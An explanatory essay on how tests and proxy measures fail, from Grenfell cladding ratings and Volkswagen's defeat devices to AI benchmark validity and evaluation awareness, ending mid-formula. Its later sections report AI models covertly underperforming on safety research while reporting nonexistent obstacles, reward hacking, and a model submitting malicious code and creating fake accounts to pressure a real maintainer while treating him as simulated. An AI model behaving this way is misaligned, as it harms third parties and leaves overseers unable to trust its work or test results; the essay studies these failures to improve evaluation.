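The 1965 rules partly dealt with this. They allowed cladding with a combustible base to be Class 0 only if a non-combustible layer at least an eighth of an inch (3.2 millimetres) thick covered its exposed face and no air could reach the other side. Aluminium skins on panels like Grenfell's are typically half a millimetre thick. The government dropped this route to Class 0 in 1972, but from 1985 its guidance defined Class 0 so loosely that a reader could think cladding qualified if its surface was suitable, whatever lay behind it.

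### What officials knew before the fire

After a fatal cladding fire in the Scottish town of Irvine in 1999, a parliamentary committee concluded that the small-scale tests were not fully effective for judging cladding. It recommended that all cladding systems either be entirely non-combustible or pass a full-scale test, and said that reasonable precautions should not have to wait for a fire that killed many people. The government's 2000 guidance mentioned the full-scale test, but only as an alternative to Class 0.

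The government then paid the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a fire-testing and research organisation, to compare the methods. In 2001 and 2002 BRE burned 14 complete cladding systems and tested many of the products separately. Eleven of the 14 systems failed, according to Dezeen's *UK government told Grenfell cladding was dangerous 15 years before fire*, and the one with polyethylene-cored panels did worst.

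| Test of the polyethylene-cored panel | Result |
|---|---|
| Small-scale British tests | Class 0, so acceptable on a tall building |
| European test in a corner 1.5 metres high, with a burner representing a wastepaper bin on fire | Staff put the fire out early; roughly Class D, two classes below the European alternative to Class 0 |
| Full-scale test on a wall at least 8 metres high | Over the temperature limit within three minutes; flames 20 metres high after five |

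The European test was much smaller than the full-scale one but still exposed the problem, so a better proxy was available without burning an entire wall for every product.

BRE's report said only that the guidance might need further consideration. BRE's scientists told the Grenfell Tower Inquiry that deciding what to do was the government's job, while the responsible official thought BRE should have explained what the results meant. The government did not warn the industry, publish the results or remove Class 0 from the guidance. The Inquiry found no evidence that anyone had deliberately decided to ignore a danger, and thought the results had probably been set aside and forgotten.

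Two officials also believed that the law already ruled out the panels, because it required external walls to adequately resist the spread of fire. This is a weak defence because following the guidance counted as evidence of complying with the law, so a builder had little reason to suspect that panels with the recommended rating could make a wall illegal.

The government had a second chance to notice the problem when Britain adopted the European fire classes and it commissioned tests to find out which one best matched Class 0. Of 35 Class 0 products, 31 reached European Class B or better, and four reached only C, D or E. The government chose Class B as the counterpart, and from 2002 its guidance accepted either rating. It does not appear to have checked whether the four exceptions were in wide use, even though one bad product on a tower can be enough for a disastrous fire.

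### Dishonest makers and a weak measure

The companies' misconduct was a separate failure. The Inquiry blamed "systematic dishonesty" by the makers and sellers of the panels and insulation, and found that Arconic, which made the panels, had concealed for years how dangerous they could be. When BRE tested 11 products sold as Class 0, seven failed to achieve that classification. Either their makers had misdescribed them or the test results were hard to reproduce, and nobody followed this up.

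Honest makers and stricter certificate checks would have dealt with those seven products, but not with the polyethylene-cored panel, because it was one of the four that passed. The guidance of the time would have allowed an honest company to sell it for use on a tower with a genuine Class 0 result.

### What has changed since Grenfell

The government has banned metal panels with unmodified polyethylene cores from the external walls of buildings of any height. It has also banned most materials rated below European Class A2 from the walls of residential buildings over 18 metres. One way to qualify for A2 includes grinding the material to powder and burning it in oxygen, so a metal skin can't protect the core. The material may release at most 3 megajoules of heat per kilogram, and polyethylene releases about 46. In March 2025 the government removed the British reaction-to-fire classes, including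 Class 0, from its guidance.

These changes fix the measure for new buildings, but a lot of cladding installed under the old one is still in place. In late 2025, government figures showed that repairs were complete on only about a third of the more than 5,000 residential buildings over 11 metres with known unsafe cladding.

The full-scale test, which some other buildings can still use, also has limits. Under the criteria published in 2013, a system fails mainly if the temperature five metres above the fire opening rises by more than 600°C for at least 30 seconds in the first 15 minutes. The laboratory must record falling debris and collapse, but neither causes the system to fail. A wall that dropped burning pieces on people escaping below could therefore pass. The Inquiry recommended developing new test methods, partly because existing ones don't provide enough information to decide whether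 residents can safely stay in their flats during a fire.

### Speed limits measured by distance

Since July 2024, all new cars sold in the EU have needed a system that works out the speed limit, usually from a camera and a digital map, and warns drivers who exceed it. The approval test is fairly realistic because it takes place on public roads, in daylight and darkness. Its weakness is how it combines the results.

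The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires a drive of about 400 kilometres and scores it as follows:

score = distance with the correct limit / total distance × 100%

To pass, a car needs at least 90% overall and at least 80% each on urban roads, country roads and motorways.

Suppose the speed limit changes ten times on a 100-kilometre trip, and the car shows the wrong limit for 400 metres after each change. It is wrong for 10 × 0.4 = 4 kilometres, so it scores (100 − 4) / 100 = 96% and passes easily. But it was late to register every change, and a driver relying on it at 50 kilometres per hour would have the wrong limit for 29 seconds each time. Most of the score comes from long stretches where the car only has to keep showing the same number.

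Thatcham Research, a British centre that tests cars for insurers, found a similar gap on real roads in 2026. It tested three cars and scored each by distance and by the share of speed-limit changes it got right. FleetPoint reports the results for the weakest and the best, which Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* identifies as an MG and a BMW i5.

| Car | Correct by distance | Changes read correctly |
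|---|---|---|
| Weakest (MG) | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Best (BMW i5) | 98.39% | 90.3% |

Both cars are above the EU's 90% threshold, although the MG got about one change in four wrong. Counting changes also separates the cars more clearly, by 16 percentage points instead of 7. Three cars are too few to show how common the problem is, but they do show that the two scores can diverge.

The EU test does partly check for late readings. Assessors must drive the car past at least three signs with numbers on them, and the car must show each new limit within two seconds. But a system that reads 74.3% of changes correctly would get three in a row right about 41% of the time (0.743³), and probably more often in the test, where the signs have to be undamaged and clearly visible. During the long drive, assessors must check that the car adopts each new limit at a "reasonable distance" from the point where it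 applies, but the regulation doesn't define that distance.

Thatcham wants regulators to score how well cars identify speed-limit changes, as well as scoring distance. Euro NCAP, the independent body that gives new cars their safety stars, already sets a threshold of 80% for identifying these changes in its new road test, according to What Car?'s *2026 car safety update*. If its method gave the same results as Thatcham's, the BMW would reach the threshold and the MG would not.

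Even the share of changes is only a proxy for danger, because it counts all mistakes equally. Showing 60 in a 70 zone is a nuisance, but showing 70 outside a school could contribute to a death. All three of Thatcham's cars sometimes displayed limits that don't exist on British roads, including 100 miles per hour. If the cruise control uses such a reading, the car may speed up or brake unexpectedly. A better score would give more weight to errors that are large, overstate the limit or occur near pedestrians.

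### Whether AI benchmarks measure what they claim to

Researchers who test AI models call this a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test score supports a claim about what the test is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can measure directly, such as personality. "Reasoning" and "harmlessness" in AI models raise the same difficulty.

A model can score well on a test without having the property the test is meant to measure. A model that has memorised a mathematics benchmark can answer every question correctly without being able to solve a new one. In a safety test that counts harmful answers, a model can get a perfect score by refusing any request worded like those in the test, while still answering the same requests when they are phrased differently.

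Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well benchmark designers deal with this. They began with 46,114 articles from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024, of which 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model and then 29 experts removed those that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, leaving 445 for the experts to review in detail.

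| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that they measured it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with human performance | 32.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, means different things to different people, so two honest designers can build tests that give conflicting results for the same model. Just over 40% of the benchmarks scored answers only by exact match, so a model can lose marks for an unexpected format even when it has solved the problem.

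The source of a benchmark's questions also affects what it measures. Some benchmarks reuse the AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a language model would handle awkward numbers.

A test's validity depends on the claim it is used to support. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular problem set, generally valid as a test of school mathematics, although models did noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because they had already seen some of the originals in training. But the problems require reading and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so the score is weaker evidence about logical reasoning in general. A similar problem arose when the government applied Class 0, a rating based on room linings, to towers.

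To separate these abilities, the researchers suggest testing each one on its own. If a model fails a word problem but can solve the same sum written as an equation, it probably struggled with the reading. They also recommend comparing benchmarks. Two reasoning tests should rank models in a similar order, and if a reasoning test's ranking matches a vocabulary test's just as closely, the reasoning test may be measuring vocabulary.

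The 47% of benchmarks without such evidence may still be valid, since the review shows only that their designers didn't present it. Some of the reviewers' judgements were also uncertain. When two experts assessed the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, including some that developers rely on most, and newer benchmarks may be better. Still, buyers and regulators shouldn't treat a benchmark's name as proof of what it measures, just as job applicants shouldn't assume that New York's "bias audit" covers every kind of bias.

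### How often to recheck a proxy

Defenders of proxies reply that measuring harm directly is often slow, expensive or unethical. It would be unethical to feed suspect milk to babies and wait for kidney stones, or to set fire to an occupied tower. Finding out whether one speed-limit system saves more lives than another would take years of crash records. Even in AI, where testing is comparatively cheap, free-text answers cost more to score than multiple-choice ones, though they are more realistic.

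This is a good reason to use proxies, but testers still need to check them. They can run the cheap test on every product and occasionally compare its results with a more direct measure on a small sample. BRE needed only 14 large fires to show what was wrong with Class 0. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety similarly compared its crash ratings with road deaths.

A fixed schedule helps, but some changes call for an immediate recheck. One is a new material or design, because the evidence behind the proxy comes from older products. Another is a new financial reward for a high score, which gives people a reason to look for ways to raise the score without improving what it is meant to measure. AI developers face both, since they release new models every few months and the best results get a lot of publicity, so two-year-old evidence that a benchmark is valid may be weak.

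Rechecking also achieves little if nobody has to act on the result. Evidence of the weakness was available a year before the milk scandal and about 15 years before Grenfell. A regulator can make action more likely by publishing every comparison and naming the person who must decide, by a set date, whether to keep the measure.

The EU included part of this check in its rules on speed-limit assistance. Manufacturers had to report how much of the time drivers kept the system on and how often they overrode the limits it showed, and the regulation called for an assessment by the end of 2025. But it didn't require them to report how often the system misread a limit. The figures could therefore show that drivers were switching the system off, but not whether misreadings were the reason.

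## Checking whether the product can recognise the test

A test can measure the right thing under realistic conditions and still give the wrong answer if the product behaves differently when tested. Suppose a laboratory asks every talking toy bear the same twenty questions, and the bear's software contains a list of them. The bear gives careful answers to those questions and careless answers to all others. It passes, and repeating the test would not reveal the problem.

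To behave differently in a test, a product needs some signal that separates the test from ordinary use and some way of changing what it does in response. A toy bear has neither, and the thread holding its eyes is as strong in a laboratory as in a nursery. Software can have both. A person who wants the product to pass may link the two, or, in AI, a training process may link them without anyone intending it.

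A fixed test is easier for a product to recognise because its signals are the same every time. Makers can also exploit a fixed test through ordinary design, as carmakers did when they strengthened only the side of the car that insurers crash-tested. That car would perform just as well in the same crash on a road, whereas a product that recognises the test may perform worse in use even under identical conditions.

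### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. To certify a car, a laboratory used to place it on rollers. A driver then followed a published sequence of speeds while instruments analysed the exhaust.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. American limits were stricter than European ones, and the group hoped to find clean cars it could show Europe as an example. The engineers connected a portable analyser to each car's exhaust pipe and drove through Californian cities, along highways and into the hills. They also drove one car to Seattle and back. Their report came out in May 2014.

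| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the US limit | On laboratory rollers |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | Within the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Within the limit |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit, except when climbing hills | Not tested |

The high road readings alone would have proved little. But the BMW's results made it unlikely that the routes were too demanding for any diesel, and the Volkswagens' clean laboratory results made it unlikely that they were broken. The report did not name the manufacturers or accuse anyone of cheating.

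California's air regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Volkswagen to explain. The company blamed technical problems and recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update, but California then tested the cars and found that emissions were still too high. With the regulators refusing to approve its new diesels, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its software identified the official test and ran the emission controls fully only during it. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software. Weaker controls on the road reduced wear on the exhaust filter and, in some models, used less exhaust-cleaning fluid.

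American law already prohibited this. It defines a "defeat device" as any part or program that weakens the emission controls in normal driving, with narrow exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. There was therefore no scope gap. The laboratories had also run the test correctly. The test was blind because a car that met the emission limits only on the rollers would always pass.

A week after making the violation public, the EPA told all carmakers that it might now test their cars under any conditions that drivers could reasonably expect to meet, but it did not say which conditions it would choose. This was fair to honest makers, who already knew their emission controls had to work in normal driving and did not need to know the exact test conditions.

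### Europe's test on public roads

European researchers had known for years that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. In 2014, the International Council on Clean Transportation reviewed measurements of 15 modern diesel cars and found that their emissions averaged about seven times the European limit. The EU was already working on a road test, and the scandal added to the pressure to finish it.

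New types of car have had to pass the road test since September 2017. A tester fits a portable analyser to the car and drives it for 90 to 120 minutes through a town, on country roads and on a motorway. At first, a diesel could emit up to 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. From September 2023 the EU reduced this to 88 milligrams for new types, or 1.1 times the limit.

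Recognising this test is less useful to a cheat, because traffic and routes vary and the emission controls must work in a wide range of situations. But the trip still has to stay within published ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style. Roadside sensors avoid even those limits by shining a beam of light through the exhaust of passing cars. Nobody does anything to the car, so its software has nothing to detect. The TRUE Initiative, which runs such measurements in European cities, has found much lower emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from older ones. Each car passes through the beam in about a second, so the method is better for comparing models than for judging a single car.

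A program can also have the effect of a defeat device without detecting a test. The update that Volkswagen installed to repair its European cars kept one of the main emission controls fully effective only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33°C. The laboratory test ran at 20 to 30°C, so the control was always fully effective during the test. Volkswagen argued that reducing it in the cold protected the engine. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the update was itself a defeat device, and that protecting the engine could not justify one that would operate for most of the year.

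### Fuel figures that nobody had to fake

Official fuel consumption figures still come from laboratory tests, although the EU began replacing the old driving cycle with a more realistic one in 2017. Since 2021 new cars have also had to record the fuel they use, so the official figures can be compared with actual consumption across hundreds of thousands of drivers. In its first report on these records, in 2024, the European Commission found that petrol cars registered in 2021 used 23.7% more fuel than their certified figure and diesels 18.1% more. Plug-in hybrids, which have a petrol or diesel engine and a battery that owners can charge from the mains, used about 3.5 times their certified figure.

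The gap for plug-in hybrids has since grown. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, analysed the official records in 2025 and found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted nearly five times their certified amount of carbon dioxide.

Most of this gap comes from the rules' assumption about how much a typical owner drives on the battery. The certified figure is an average of battery and engine driving, weighted by that assumed share. Transport & Environment put the assumed electric share at 84% and the real one at 27%. If the engine uses the same fuel per kilometre whenever it runs, real consumption will be (1 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.84) = 0.73 / 0.16 ≈ 4.6 times the certified figure. The car can behave identically in the laboratory and on the road and still produce this gap, because owners charge it less often than assumed.

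These cars need a more accurate assumption about how much of their driving is electric, and surprise tests would not provide one. In 2023 the EU adopted rules that lower the assumed share, starting with new vehicle types in 2025, with a second reduction scheduled for 2027.

An investigator can tell whether a product was designed to defeat a test or the test is unrepresentative by changing details of the test that shouldn't matter. Germany's motor transport authority did this on 53 diesel models after the Volkswagen scandal, running the laboratory cycle with changes such as starting with a warm engine. A warm engine should not produce far more nitrogen oxides than a cold one, so if emissions jump, the software may be responding to the test, although the maker may have a technical explanation. If emissions rise only when the car goes faster or uphill, the laboratory cycle is probably too gentle.

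### Detecting a test, saying so and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests, but a model can develop this ability without anyone programming it. Its training text includes descriptions of benchmarks, and test questions often look unlike what a real user would write.

A model can detect a test without mentioning it, and a model that mentions a test has not necessarily changed its behaviour. The result is misleading only if the behaviour changes, but detection and mentions are easier to measure.

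*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could detect tests. The researchers collected 746 transcripts of AI sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, including ordinary chats and longer coding tasks. A model read each transcript and answered up to five closed questions, such as whether the interaction seemed to have arisen naturally. Its score for the transcript was the share of its answers that pointed to a test. Because some questions worked well for some models and badly for others, the researchers chose the best set for each model using a fifth of the transcripts.

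They summarised the results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). At each of the three commercial developers, the newest model scored highest.

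Part of the score may reflect writing style. Li and colleagues found that every model they compared was more likely to recognise a real conversation as real if one particular Claude model had written the answers. Which model wrote the answers explained about 11% of the variation in scores, so they added a partial correction. The benchmark also asks models directly about finished transcripts, so it measures whether a model can detect a test when prompted, not whether it would notice one during a task and act on it.

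A simple calculation shows how much detection could matter if a model did act on it. Let *d* be the share of tests that the model takes for tests, and *f* the share of real conversations that it mistakes for tests. If the model misbehaves only when it believes that a conversation is real, then

misbehaviour in use / misbehaviour in tests = (1 − *f*) / (1 − *d*)

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests (*d*) and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests (*f*), which is about what an AUROC of 0.88 would allow. If it misbehaves only in conversations it takes for real, and in 10% of those, it will misbehave in 0.2 × 10% = 2% of tests and 0.8 × 10% = 8% of real conversations. The tests would then underestimate the problem by a factor of four. For Volkswagen's software, *d* was close to 100% and *f* close to zero, so laboratory tests revealed almost none of the excess emissions.

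*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports eight experiments on 37 models whose weights anyone can download. The models had a modest ability to distinguish tests from real requests. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people, and 13 did not clearly beat chance. Some apparent detection was only recognition of a format. When the researchers put real requests into benchmark style and test requests into casual style, one model's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

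The researchers also gave 35 of the models harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. The models may have become more careful whenever the wording stressed that their answer had consequences, rather than behaving well just for an examiner.

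Nayan and colleagues then compared measures of evaluation awareness, including how well models detected tests, how much their behaviour changed and how strongly their internal signals reflected the difference. Only one of the 15 correlations between measures was statistically significant. A low score on any one measure is therefore poor evidence that a model's test results can be trusted. The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the correlations could be stronger in frontier models.

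A model's statements about being in a test are just as unreliable a guide to whether it has detected one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a pattern in the internal activity of six open models that separated test prompts from real ones. In every model, at least one layer separated them with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign that it had noticed the test. Prompts with a stronger internal signal were hardly more likely to produce a statement about being tested, with correlations below 0.19. An evaluator who counts only explicit statements could miss most cases where a model detects the test.

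A high count is still a warning. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend, because the model's output so often stated that it was being tested. The decision was reasonable because the evaluator could not tell whether good behaviour came from alignment or from recognising the tests. A testing regime should allow "no verdict" as a result, because an evaluator who must choose between pass and fail will probably pass a model that has done nothing wrong during the tests.

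OpenAI reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, in a system card quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Evaluators look for such signs in a model's visible reasoning, which is becoming less dependable. In one set of tests, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

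Test environments can also reveal more than their designers realise. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent inside one of its isolated test systems had worked out the institute's name, despite the staff's initial precautions, and had inferred the identity of a human operator.

### Testing a new model on old conversations

OpenAI has tried to avoid recognisable tests by building one from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

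1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations between users and an existing model, after software has removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real service.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
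4. Another AI model grades the replies for each listed kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies becomes the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same grading to the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The method doesn't use invented scenarios, so the model has few clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often in the simulation as in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations.

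The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The comparison was limited to disallowed content, such as sexual material, because OpenAI had no challenging prompts for the other kinds of misbehaviour. When a kind of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. The challenging prompts were right 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. Across all the tracked kinds of misbehaviour that changed by that much, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

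The challenging prompts are still useful for testing how a model handles difficult cases. They are a poor guide to how often something goes wrong because they leave out the ordinary conversations that make up nearly all use.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared the simulation with a simpler forecast, which was harder to beat. It assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay exactly as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds, but not more accurate overall, because many rates had barely changed. It was more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Forecasts matter most for large changes, although nobody knows in advance which rates will change.

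The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets credit in training for something its developers didn't intend. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. A developer relying on the forecast would have thought the problem had almost disappeared.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but this one didn't, so the main fault lay in the simulated conditions rather than in the use of an older model's conversations. Tools such as web search are hard to simulate because their results depend on the state of the outside world. The researchers estimate that with perfectly realistic conditions, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The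 21-fold error may therefore be fixable, but for now the method remains unreliable for some behaviour.

The study of OpenAI's traffic left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The new model also wrote only one reply in each conversation, so the simulation could miss problems that develop as a user responds to the model. Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's records, but the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats. Forecasts from WildChat were weaker but still informative, so an outsider could at least roughly check the company's figures.

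Realistic conversations do not help if the grader misses the misbehaviour. OpenAI later simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and Financial Express reports that GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's researchers had noticed GPT-6 Astra quietly doing poor work on safety research, and the company's monitors mostly failed to flag it.

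### Replaying an attack on a real project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on and that the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

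During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its real targets as simulated characters, justifying its bad behaviour by wrongly treating real people as part of a test. This is nearly the reverse of the Volkswagen case, in which the car's software behaved well when it correctly detected a test.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. The researchers took the summary of earlier work the model had been relying on shortly before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the responses, so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they gave the model the same information and asked whether an attack would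 be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would break the rules and harm a real person. But its attack rate did not change, and it continued the attack in every run even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Asking Mythos 5 only what it thought of the attack would not have revealed this failure. Six of the seven models in the experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

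Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was engaging in a kind of motivated reasoning, because its mistakes always favoured continuing. For example, the model often concluded that the project's maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

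The institute also built 100 new simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the share in which its reasoning included a statement that the results from its tools were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
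| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Recognising the test could distort these figures in either direction. GPT-6 Astra usually stated, correctly, that its results were fake, so it may have attacked more readily than it would have on the real internet. A model that suspects a test of its alignment may hold back. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's newer models did so much more often.

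The drop from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 could therefore mean that Anthropic made the model safer, that the model became better at spotting this kind of test, or both. The institute could not determine which. It still advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. The July incident supports this advice, because the model said it was in a simulation when it was not.

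### The same code under two descriptions

OpenAI's researchers began to notice odd failures in GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. During safety research, the model abandoned working solutions, added unnecessary steps and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project stalled for days until the researcher switched models.

To check whether the topic of the work was the cause, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese technology site's account of the study, the tasks in each pair used technically identical code and differed only in names, comments and documentation, which presented one task as safety research and the other as research on making AI more capable. OpenAI measured how much of the work each model completed against a hidden checklist. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety description and 16% under the capabilities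 description. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

OpenAI then removed certain runs to see what was behind the gap.

| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs where the reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs where the reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Anyone looking for refusals or admissions would therefore have missed most of the gap. Ethical doubt seems to be involved, but the last row does not prove that it caused the poor work. The model might express doubts mainly in tasks where it would have struggled anyway, in which case removing those runs would shrink the gap even if the doubts had no effect.

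OpenAI found no evidence that the model was trying to hide its abilities or hold back safety research as a strategy. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who thinks the model probably finds some of the tasks questionable but doesn't want to refuse openly. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which fits that explanation. Neel Nanda, another researcher quoted in the post, objects that an aligned model would have told the user. Both can be right, since a model may have understandable doubts and still mislead the people who rely on its work.

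The study showed that the description of a task can change the result even when the technical work is the same, but it did not measure whether GPT-6 Astra could recognise an evaluation. The effect of the description is a serious problem for evaluators who measure dangerous abilities, because their tasks often look like safety research. A model that does less when a task is described as safety research will seem less capable than it is.

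### What a comparison cannot settle

Comparing the same product under two conditions can reveal a difference, but that difference may have several explanations. The table lists common results and evidence that could help choose between the explanations.

| Result | Possible explanations | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The product does better in the test than in use | It recognises the test, or real use is harder | Change only details that should not matter |
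| It does equally well under both conditions | It does not respond to tests, or both conditions look like tests to it | Compare with records of actual use |
| A newer version does better on the same test | It is safer, or it recognises the test more often | Track both versions in use |
| The product does worse when it appears to know it is in a test | It sees no harm in a simulation, or it would behave the same way elsewhere | Check for similar behaviour in use |

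A finding of no difference is especially easy to misread. GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well on both versions of OpenAI's paired tasks, but both versions were tests, so the comparison could not show whether the model behaved differently outside tests. The engineers in West Virginia avoided this problem by measuring the same cars on the road. OpenAI also had some evidence from outside its tests, in its employees' everyday use of GPT-6 Astra. In 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests, the model's reasoning included an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user. The difference was in the same direction as in the experiment, but this was not a controlled comparison, because people bring different work to the two subjects.

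A comparison cannot establish intent either. The road measurements showed that something was wrong with the Volkswagens, but only the company's admission and later study of the software showed that the cause was deliberate. AI developers can examine a model's training and internal activity, but they often find no clear answer. OpenAI found that the gap in GPT-6 Astra's work grew from almost zero to six points during one stage of training, but could not identify the exact cause.

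A regulator often doesn't need to know the intent behind a violation. The limit on nitrogen oxides protects people's lungs, and a car that exceeds it on the road does the same damage whether its software recognised the test or its engineers designed it badly. The cause matters mainly for choosing a penalty and a repair. It matters more for repairing an AI system than a car, because training a model to pass a test it can recognise may teach it to behave well only during that test.

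One safeguard is to start with limited use and stop when real behaviour differs from the test results. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company did this with a model trained to work on its own for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access. Later models can learn to recognise the new evaluations too, especially if developers train them on those cases, so it makes sense to keep some cases out of training and use them only for checking.

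## Working out how much a run of passes can prove

A test can look for the right failure under realistic conditions and still be too small to find it. OpenAI reported "calculator hacking" in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. Someone who checked 1,000 of those replies at random would have about a 70% chance of finding no cases, since (1 − 0.000352)^1,000 ≈ 0.70.

### The rule of three

Suppose a product fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

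(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

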